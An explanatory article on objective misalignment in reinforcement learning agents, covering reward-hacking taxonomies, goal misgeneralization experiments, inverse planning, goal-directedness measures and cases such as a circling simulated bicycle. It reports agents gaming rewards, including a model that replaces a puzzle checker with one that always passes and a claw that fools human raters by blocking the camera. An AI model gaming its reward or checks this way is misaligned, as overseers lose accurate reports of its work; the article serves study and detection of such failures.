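# Objective misalignment in learned agents: how systematic deviation from intended behaviour is identified

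## What objective misalignment means

Objective misalignment is a systematic departure of a learned agent's behaviour from what its designers intended. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and gradually learns to act in ways that score better. Designers can rarely capture everything they want in the reward, and even when they do, the agent may learn to pursue something that merely correlated with it in training. People then notice odd behaviour, but agents also behave oddly when they lack skill, are still experimenting or, occasionally, have found a better way of doing the job than anyone had thought of. Unusual behaviour alone therefore does not show that an agent pursues the wrong objective.

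A robot crossing a storeroom to a shelf might go round by the far wall and take 30 steps instead of the 12 it needs, but it still reaches the shelf. A trained agent can also play a game well while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

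An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one complete run, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions in it. The robot's trajectory consists of its thirty moves and the positions it passed through. The intended objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve, which for the robot is a quick and safe arrival at the shelf. The behavioural objective is whatever the agent's behaviour appears to optimise. Langosco and colleagues describe the maze player's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

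A behavioural objective describes, from the outside, the goal a system appears to pursue, and more than one goal may fit the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, even if the model does not represent the goal internally or have any desire to pursue it.

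The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on. The true reward measures what the designers actually wanted, and they may not be able to compute it.

### The definition and its neighbours

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) list objective misalignment as one of six categories of reward hacking in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. (The six categories come from the July 2025 text; they revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.) They describe objective misalignment as "systematic deviation from intended behavioral patterns" and list unusual action sequences, behavioural anomalies and expert disagreement as indicators. Their examples are a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths and a game agent that ignores objectives, and they rate the severity as low to medium.

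These indicators are less precise than they seem. An action sequence is unusual only by comparison with other sequences. A behavioural anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under some stated model of normal behaviour, so a different model yields different anomalies. "Expert disagreement" could mean that experts reject what the agent did or that they disagree with each other about it, and the taxonomy doesn't specify which. The word "systematic" does exclude some cases, such as an agent that deviates from intended behaviour once in fifty episodes.

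Objective misalignment has five sister categories. In specification gaming, the agent satisfies the reward as written but violates its intent, like a Tetris player that pauses the game to avoid losing. In reward tampering, the agent directly interferes with the mechanism that computes the reward. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, gives the example of a model that replaces the checking function of a number puzzle with one that always returns a pass. In proxy optimization, the agent improves a measure that correlates poorly with the true objective, such as clicks instead of user satisfaction. Exploitation patterns are the systematic use of bugs and edge cases in the environment, such as glitches in a physics simulator. In wireheading, the agent tries to change its own reward processing or perception, as when a robot manipulates its sensors.

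Most of these definitions are based on how the failure arises, such as through a loosely written reward or a bug, whereas objective misalignment is defined by how the behaviour looks. One episode can therefore fit both kinds of definition. Shihab and colleagues classify a boat-racing agent that circles for checkpoints as specification gaming, but it is also plainly a game agent that ignores the objective. The other categories also overlap, as Shihab and colleagues' table lists direct modification of the reward signal under both tampering and wireheading.

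A simpler division has a milder form of the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) splits reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment leaves a loophole. Designers must rewrite the reward in the first case and usually fix bugs or add constraints in the second. But the reward and the environment together specify the task, so the boundary is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges. Still, both categories suggest a kind of repair, which the term "objective misalignment" alone does not, because it leaves the cause open.

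Objective misalignment also doesn't fit neatly under its parent category, reward hacking. Shihab and colleagues define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward to achieve high scores without fulfilling the intended objective. An agent that takes inefficient paths may be scoring badly, in which case it hasn't exploited any flaw. They cite Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* for objective misalignment, but a technical analysis for tampering. It seems best to use "objective misalignment" for the observation, a systematic deviation whatever its cause, and to argue for the cause separately.

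### Five explanations for one detour

Suppose the storeroom robot earns a large reward at the shelf and loses a little for every step. A single 30-step trajectory could have at least five explanations.

| Explanation | How it could produce the detour | Training reward | Is the agent competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The designers added a bonus for passing floor markers, and the markers line the far wall | High | Yes |
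| Misgeneralized goal | In training the shelf always stood at the far wall, and the robot still goes there before it turns to the shelf | High in training, lower in the new room | Yes |
| Capability failure | The robot cannot make out the gap on the direct way and blunders round | Low | No |
| Random exploration | The training algorithm makes the robot try random moves, and these carried it off course | Usually low in that episode | The episode does not show it |
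| Good solution nobody expected | The direct way crosses a wet patch on which the robot slips and loses time | High | Yes |

Exploration is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it can be switched off and the robot run again to see whether the detour comes back. Competence and reward distinguish some of the remaining cases. However, the robot that collects marker bonuses and the robot that avoids the wet floor have identical entries in both columns, although the first is reward hacking and the second is good work. Only the true reward distinguishes them, and determining it requires someone to specify what the designers wanted, including how much a few extra steps matter to them.

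Defining the true objective can take effort. Shihab and colleagues had three researchers and two practitioners propose one for each of their environments, then ran three rounds of rating with a threshold of 80% agreement. They acknowledge that their framework needs well-defined true objectives, which limits its use where people contest them.

The table has another gap, because "systematic deviation", taken literally, also covers a capability failure if the robot makes the same mistake every time. A detector that flags this mistake correctly identifies a deviation, but its users can't infer from the result whether the robot has the wrong goal.

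### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and capability failure

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to the designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting that misspecification. It cites a policy trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The policy instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and its human supervisors rewarded it because this looked like grasping.

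In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though the training reward was correct. This happens when a simpler goal matched the intended one throughout training but no longer does afterwards, as with the keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking by the agent's score on the reward function. A reward-hacking agent scores highly, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly in the new environment because it pursues a different goal. They acknowledge that the distinction can blur, since a designer may choose a proxy that works well in training and fails elsewhere, and the resulting behaviour can look much the same.

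Shah and colleagues set goal misgeneralization beside capability failure in a single agent. It moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. A correct visit earns positive reward and an incorrect one negative reward, and the agent can observe the reward it has received. During training a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then changed the conditions in two ways:

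- They flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure.
- They replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and piled up negative reward, which is goal misgeneralization.

The researchers would have wanted the agent in the second condition to follow the partner at first, notice the negative reward and start to explore for itself. Their definition therefore requires that the agent still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, which Langosco and colleagues do not require. If the agent lacks them, the researchers count the case as a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looks. They consider an agent to have a capability if a little further tuning would quickly bring it out, and they call that definition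 provisional.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion instead. Take a trajectory τ and work out how probable it is under two hypotheses. On one, a goal-directed agent produced it, and one averages over the rewards R that the agent might be pursuing:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over all candidate rewards R.

A trajectory can be explained by an "agent", meaning a policy that optimises some objective, or by a "device", meaning a policy that optimises nothing. The trajectory's probability under each hypothesis is an average over the possible agents or devices. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

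They computed this in a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. A policy that walked to the goal's old position was assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere was assigned 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999. The calculation can therefore identify goal-directed behaviour, but low reward is needed to show that the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

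Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward those results will bring. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the reward estimate is systematically off, they may make things worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

In the sphere world, doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, far better than following the wrong partner. This matters for the taxonomy's "low to medium" severity rating, which may well be fair for the detours and ignored objectives that people have observed, but is poor evidence about what the same agent would do with the same goal in another environment.

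### Measuring how well a detector works

Several later sections concern detectors, programs that flag suspicious episodes. Suppose people review 1,000 episodes and judge 40 of them misaligned. A detector flags 42 episodes, 32 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 32 of 42, or 76%. Recall is the share of misaligned episodes that the detector flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of episodes without misalignment that it flags, here 10 of 960, or about 1%. Papers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 78% in this example.

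Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a detector that never flags anything is correct on about 96% of these episodes. Precision also needs care because it depends on how common misalignment is. If the same 40 cases were among 10,000 episodes, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector would still catch 32 but would raise about 104 false alarms, and precision would drop from 76% to roughly 24%.

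Many detectors score each episode, and users choose a threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random misaligned episode scores higher than a random harmless one, and chance gives 50%. With 40 misaligned and 960 harmless episodes there are 38,400 such pairs, so an AUROC of 80% means that the detector orders about 30,700 of them correctly. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on the number of harmless episodes, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise a very large number of false alarms.

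All these figures depend on who decided which 40 episodes were misaligned and what criteria they used. If the judges marked episodes that looked odd to them, a precision of 76% means only that 76% of the flagged episodes looked odd to the judges.

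## Theory: what a path can show about an agent's goal

Mazes are useful for studying how much a path can reveal about an agent's goal, because observers can count the agent's steps and compare them with the shortest route. Suppose designers train an agent to reach cheese that is in the top right corner of every training maze, as it was in one experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They then test the agent in a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, where the shortest route from the start is 8 steps to the cheese and 10 steps to the corner. After 6 steps, the agent is 10 steps from the cheese and 4 from the corner. It may be heading for the corner, or it may be looking for the cheese and doing it badly.

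### Efficiency needs a target

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path to a target divided by the length of the path the agent took. The storeroom robot that took 30 steps instead of 12 has a path efficiency of 40%. If the maze agent turns round after its 6 steps and goes straight to the cheese, it will have taken 16 steps instead of the 8 it needed, an efficiency of 50%. If it carries on to the corner, it will have taken 10 steps, the fewest possible, so its efficiency with the corner as the target is 100%.

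Path efficiency has no value for an episode in which the agent never arrives. Success weighted by path length (SPL), a common measure in research on robot navigation, counts such an episode as zero and averages over N episodes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the target in episode i and 0 if it didn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the target, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose an agent takes the shortest path to the cheese in two episodes, takes twice as many steps as necessary in a third, and fails to reach it in a fourth. Its SPL is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 62.5%. An agent that always reaches the cheese but takes 1.6 times as many steps as necessary gets the same score.

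Both measures require a specified target, but in the maze the target is in dispute. If the target is the cheese, an agent that walks to the corner every time and stops there has an SPL of zero, as does an agent that bumps into walls until time runs out.

Both measures also assume that steps are the only thing penalised. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. The example compares two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, and under both the agent makes a random move one time in ten while it learns. Q-learning estimates the value of each square as if the agent will always make the best available move from then on, so the agent learns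 the shortest route, along the cliff edge. Sarsa's estimates take the random moves into account. Squares next to the cliff then have low values because a random move can end in a fall, so the agent learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

In a grid 4 rows high and 12 columns wide, the Q-learning agent learns a 13-step route along the cliff edge. The Sarsa agent learns a 17-step route along the top row, which has a path efficiency of 76%. Both agents have the same reward, and the Sarsa agent collects more of it during training because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off the cliff. The Sarsa agent's detour is therefore not a form of misalignment. It also disappears if the designers gradually reduce the random moves to zero, because both agents then learn the short route.

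### What six steps reveal

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its path. The observer lists candidate goals, works out how an agent with each goal would probably move, and picks the goal that makes the observed path most likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the idea in 2009 to infer people's intentions from their actions.

For the maze, two candidate goals will do. The number of wasted steps under each goal is the number taken, plus the distance still to go, minus the distance at the start:

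- If the goal is the cheese, the agent has wasted 6 + 10 − 8 = 8 steps.
- If the goal is the corner, it has wasted 6 + 4 − 10 = 0 steps.

The observer also needs an assumption about how rational the agent is. Let the likelihood of a path be proportional to exp(−β × waste), where β measures how strongly the agent avoids wasted steps, and set β at 0.5. Each wasted step then makes a path about 39% less likely, and 8 of them reduce the likelihood to exp(−4), or about 0.018 of the likelihood of a path without waste. Suppose finally that the observer started out thinking the cheese ten times as likely a goal as the corner, since the designers trained the agent to fetch it. The odds of cheese to corner are now 10 × 0.018 to 1, or 0.18 to 1, and the probability of the corner is 1/1.18, about 85%. (A full calculation would divide each likelihood by a sum over all the paths the agent might have taken,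 and that sum can differ between the goals. The short version treats the two sums as equal.)

The 85% depends heavily on two numbers that the observer chose. Other choices give other probabilities for the corner:

| Assumed rationality (β) | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 10 to 1 for the cheese | Prior odds 100 to 1 for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 42% | 7% |
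| 0.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

With prior odds of 10 to 1, the two goals are equally likely at a β of about 0.29, and below that the cheese is still the more likely goal. The same six steps are therefore good evidence of a wrong goal if the agent rarely wastes a step, but poor evidence if it often does. The observer can estimate β, for example, by first running the agent in mazes where the cheese does lie in the corner, so that both goals coincide, and counting the steps it wastes. This only works if the agent navigates about as well in the new maze as in the old ones.

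The list of candidate goals matters at least as much. Suppose the direct way to the cheese passes a trap, and there is a third possible goal of reaching the cheese while staying away from the trap. The six steps waste nothing under this goal either. Suppose also that the prior weights are 10 for the plain cheese goal, 1 for the corner and 2 for the careful route. After the six steps, the careful route has a probability of 63% and the corner has only 31%, down from 85% when the list left out the careful route.

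### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general version of this problem, in which the observer tries to recover a reward from behaviour that optimises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if, in every state, the action it takes is worth at least as much as any alternative:

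Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward under R if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities, because every action is then worth the same. Any policy is therefore optimal under this reward, even one that moves the agent back and forth between two squares. Because Q is a weighted sum of rewards, multiplying a qualifying reward by any positive number, or adding two qualifying rewards together, gives another qualifying reward.

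Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds, which Langosco and colleagues summarise. Representational unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward, such as rescaling it, do not change the ranking of policies. Increasing the reward for reaching the cheese from 1 to 10 is one example. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would make different behaviour optimal in other environments. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the same path can be optimal whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese or for reaching the corner.

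Representational unidentifiability is harmless when looking for misalignment, because the possible goals would lead to the same behaviour in every maze. Experimental unidentifiability is a serious problem because it allows a misgeneralized goal to go unnoticed throughout training.

All of this takes for granted that the agent optimises its reward well. Without that assumption, the observer has to explain the behaviour by a reward together with a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions. An agent that walks straight to the corner could be any of the following:

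- a good planner with a reward for reaching the corner
- a poor planner with a reward for reaching the cheese, which takes a wrong turning at the first junction
- a perverse planner that always picks the worst action available, with a penalty for reaching the corner
- a fixed rule that produces these moves whatever the reward is

More mazes cannot rule out the perverse planner, because reversing both the planner and the reward produces the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter either, and the list above suggests why. The perverse pair takes little more than two extra minus signs to describe than the sensible pair, and a fixed rule with no reward at all may be simpler than any account that includes a real goal and real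 mistakes. The observer therefore has to assume something about how the planner works.

An observer who only has to predict where the agent will go can ignore the difference between the good planner and the perverse planner, because both lead to the same predictions in every maze. The difference between a good planner with the wrong goal and a poor planner with the right one is harder to ignore. If the designers improve the agent's navigation without changing its goal, the poor planner should start reaching the cheese, while the good planner should get to the corner even faster.

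### Varied mazes, interventions and assumptions

Observing the agent in more mazes helps with experimental unidentifiability. If the agent wastes 8 steps relative to the cheese and none relative to the corner in each of three independent mazes, the probability that the corner is the goal rises from 85% to 99.99%, with the same β and prior odds. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh use multiple tasks to resolve unidentifiability, and note that the problem remains for methods that consider only one. But the mazes have to differ in ways that separate the competing explanations. If a trap lies on the direct route to the cheese in all three, the explanation that the agent is taking a careful route to the cheese gains exactly as much support as the corner does, and remains twice as likely.

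Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach on a large scale. They trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and then placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects. There were 276 pairings, with 100 episodes for each, and the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first. For each agent they gave every object a score and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

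P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of being chosen first. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest, where guessing would be right about half the time. The training did not require the agents to be so consistent between objects they had never seen together. The scores summarise which objects an agent tends to reach, but they don't by themselves show which feature attracts it. Brown and Young had to average the scores of all objects that shared a feature to find that shape generally mattered more than colour.

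An intervention separates two particular hypotheses more directly than a varied set of mazes does, because the observer chooses one change for that purpose. If the observer removes the trap, an agent that now goes straight to the cheese counts against the corner hypothesis, while one that still walks to the corner counts against the hypothesis that it was taking a careful route around the trap. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on a game agent that always ran to the wall at the end of a level. They made the wall passable to see whether the agent would stop there. Interventions are easy in a simulated maze, but they require the observer to have thought of both hypotheses, and they are much harder to arrange for an agent that is already deployed.

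In principle, experiments of this kind can identify an agent's goal if the assumptions are strong enough. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the assumptions needed: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

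Most practical methods make a weaker assumption about rationality. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. It models behaviour as random except where the evidence requires a pattern, so better actions are more likely but mistakes remain possible. The likelihood exp(−β × waste) in the maze applies the same idea on a small scale. An assumption like this yields a definite answer from a single imperfect path, but a different β can reverse that answer, as the table of probabilities for the corner shows.

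### Agents and devices

So far the observer has assumed that the agent has some goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to test this, and Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on it. Their formula for the probability of a trajectory τ under the agent hypothesis has a counterpart for devices:

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over all candidate devices d

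If the observer considers both hypotheses equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / (P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)).

In the grid that Orseau and colleagues used, a device looks up each move in a fixed table, based only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are about 10¹⁴ possible tables. An agent heads for one of four coloured balloons, making a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't have to guess it.

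This treatment of mistakes changes the probabilities of the cheese and the corner. All six of the agent's steps brought it closer to the corner, while only two brought it closer to the cheese. Suppose exactly one of the four possible moves is best at each step. Averaging over ε then gives the path a likelihood of 1/7 if the goal is the corner and 1/8,505 if it is the cheese. With prior odds of 10 to 1 for the cheese, the probability that the goal is the corner is 99%, rather than the 85% calculated earlier. Both figures are correct under their own models of how agents go wrong, and the path doesn't show which model is right.

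Orseau and colleagues steered the system along several paths to see how the test would classify them. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, a path efficiency of 55%. The test still favoured the agent hypothesis by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reflexes explained the route less well. It classified running in circles and following walls as device behaviour. On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. The test classified this as an agent's path when the calculation allowed for a change of goal, but the device explanation fitted better when it didn't.

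The result for circling also depends on which goals the observer lists. The only candidate goals were the four balloons, and circling is a poor way to reach any of them. A boat-racing agent that circles for checkpoints pursues its reward very effectively, but an observer who left checkpoints off the list could mistake it for a device.

Langosco and colleagues generated the paths in their 20-by-20 grid from simple rules instead of taking them from trained agents. The misgeneralizing policy took a shortest path to the goal's old position. The policy with the capability failure moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed its memorised route, it followed that route to the end. The second and third columns below contain the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

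| Policy | If it is an agent | If it is a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal still in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

(The rounded logarithms for the capability failure would give about 0.05 instead of 0.0674.) Where the comparison favours the agent hypothesis, Bayes' rule can also rank the possible goals, since P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R). This calculation favoured the corner over the cheese.

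The test separated the two failures cleanly, but these were easy cases. A trained agent with a misgeneralized goal will usually waste some steps, and an incompetent agent often moves in a more orderly way than a random one. For example, an agent that misreads the maze and walks directly into the wrong room would look like an agent whose goal is in that room. Langosco and colleagues also note that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on the devices and goals the observer considers.

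### Measures of goal-directedness

More recent work replaces the choice between agent and device with a scale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by supposing that the policy optimises a particular utility function than by guessing at random. For a maze with n possible moves at each step, the formula is

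MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and π_β is a model policy that favours actions of higher utility more strongly as β increases. In the paper's example, a mouse makes a single move, left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

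A mouse that always moves away from the cheese is another perverse planner, and it also scores 0.69 because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than chance could get a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

When the utility function is unknown, an algorithm can search for the one that best predicts the behaviour. A low MEG for the intended objective and a high MEG for some other objective do not establish misalignment, because an agent that does exactly what its designers want can produce the same gap. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it, enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and computed the optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence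 of deliberate optimisation. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal.

MEG also depends on which variables the observer measures. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, but a policy may get a misleadingly low score if its goal involves variables the observer did not measure. The observer must be able to run other policies in the environment, and the method may be intractable in large environments. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the maze.

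Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They give the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MEG largely deals with this case, because it is zero for any utility function that the policy can't affect. Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. The goals of getting cheese, getting this particular piece and getting it today may all predict the same path, and an observer can always add another condition. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to model its rival's reasoning to tell whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. That reasoning includes the rival's own model of the other mouse, so the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

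The granularity problem is less damaging for designers than for philosophers, because designers only need to distinguish the intended goal from alternatives that would lead to different behaviour in use. But the problem does make a goal-directedness score hard to interpret without the list of goals used to compute it.

Capability creates a separate difficulty, because an agent may pursue the intended goal as well as it can and still do badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

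goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of capabilities − random return)

In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block, then simulated the towers that a builder with that accuracy would make. Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a model that fully used its measuring ability would average 17 cm. If the model's actual towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

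Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These models are old, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. The method is useful because it keeps an observer from mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of effort. However, it only works on tasks that divide neatly into subtasks, and a low score doesn't show what the agent is doing instead. For example, a capable agent that walks to the corner and a capable agent that gives up could both score close to zero for pursuing the cheese.

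Arghal and colleagues examined both the agent's internals and its path. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids that it could see in full, and calculated the share of its moves that were optimal. That share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, so a detour on a large grid is weaker evidence of a different goal. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference.

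The model responded to objects that merely looked like goals. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Path efficiency can't detect this preference, because both routes are optimal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Still, the key was at most a minor distraction in the grid without a door, where the model reached the goal in 98.9% of episodes and only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal.

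To find out why the model made wrong moves in ordinary grids, they trained small classifiers (probes) to reconstruct its map of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the model's detours came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. An observer who saw only the path could easily miss this distinction.

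The 57.9% is probably somewhat inflated, because the reconstructed maps were only about 70 to 75% accurate and some wrong moves would match them by chance. Arghal and colleagues also altered the activations at the positions the probes read, one layer at a time, and this didn't change the model's moves. They therefore haven't established that the model uses the map the probes reconstruct.

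## Case reports of game agents that ignore the objective

The best-known reports of agents that ignored the point of a task date from 1998 to 2019, and the earliest concerns a simulated bicycle, not a game. The behaviour surprised the researchers, even though they had set up the reward themselves and could check afterwards what the agent had earned and how. Someone watching an agent in a maze, by contrast, has to infer its goal from its path.

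### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

An agent that has to find a distant goal by trial and error may go a long time without a reward, so designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation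 that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point per metre of progress towards a goal a kilometre away and loses nothing for moving away from it. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a 50-metre radius, each lap takes it about 100 metres closer to the goal and then about 100 metres further away, earning about 100 points. Ten laps therefore earn about as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can keep going after that. A plot of the route would show the circling, but the reward total would not. Randløv's article includes such plots, drawn from above, for the balancing stage.

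### The arithmetic of loops

The same thing can happen in a race. Suppose an agent gets a one-time reward of 100 points for finishing and 3 points for every 10 steps it spends looping on part of the course. After 340 steps of looping it has 102 points, more than it would get for finishing, and after 1,000 steps it has 300.

If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the finish is 100 steps away and the agent can see how much time is left, it can score even higher by looping for 900 steps and finishing in the last 100. It gets 270 points for looping and 100 for finishing, for a total of 370. Designers who only checked whether the agent finished would miss the problem. Raising the prize for finishing to 1,000 points wouldn't stop the looping, because the agent could still collect the 270 points first.

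Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, looping forever is worth about 28 points. The prize of 100 is worth about 37 points if the finish is 100 steps away but only 22 if it is 150 steps away. An agent that maximises its discounted reward would therefore finish the race from the nearer position and loop from the further one, even with the same reward function.

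### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how designers can reward progress without creating such loops. The designers first assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

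F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. An agent then gains 100 points for moving 100 metres closer to the goal and loses them if it moves 100 metres away again, so a full lap earns no extra reward.

The general argument is short. Over a path of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and the total discounted extra reward is

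γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

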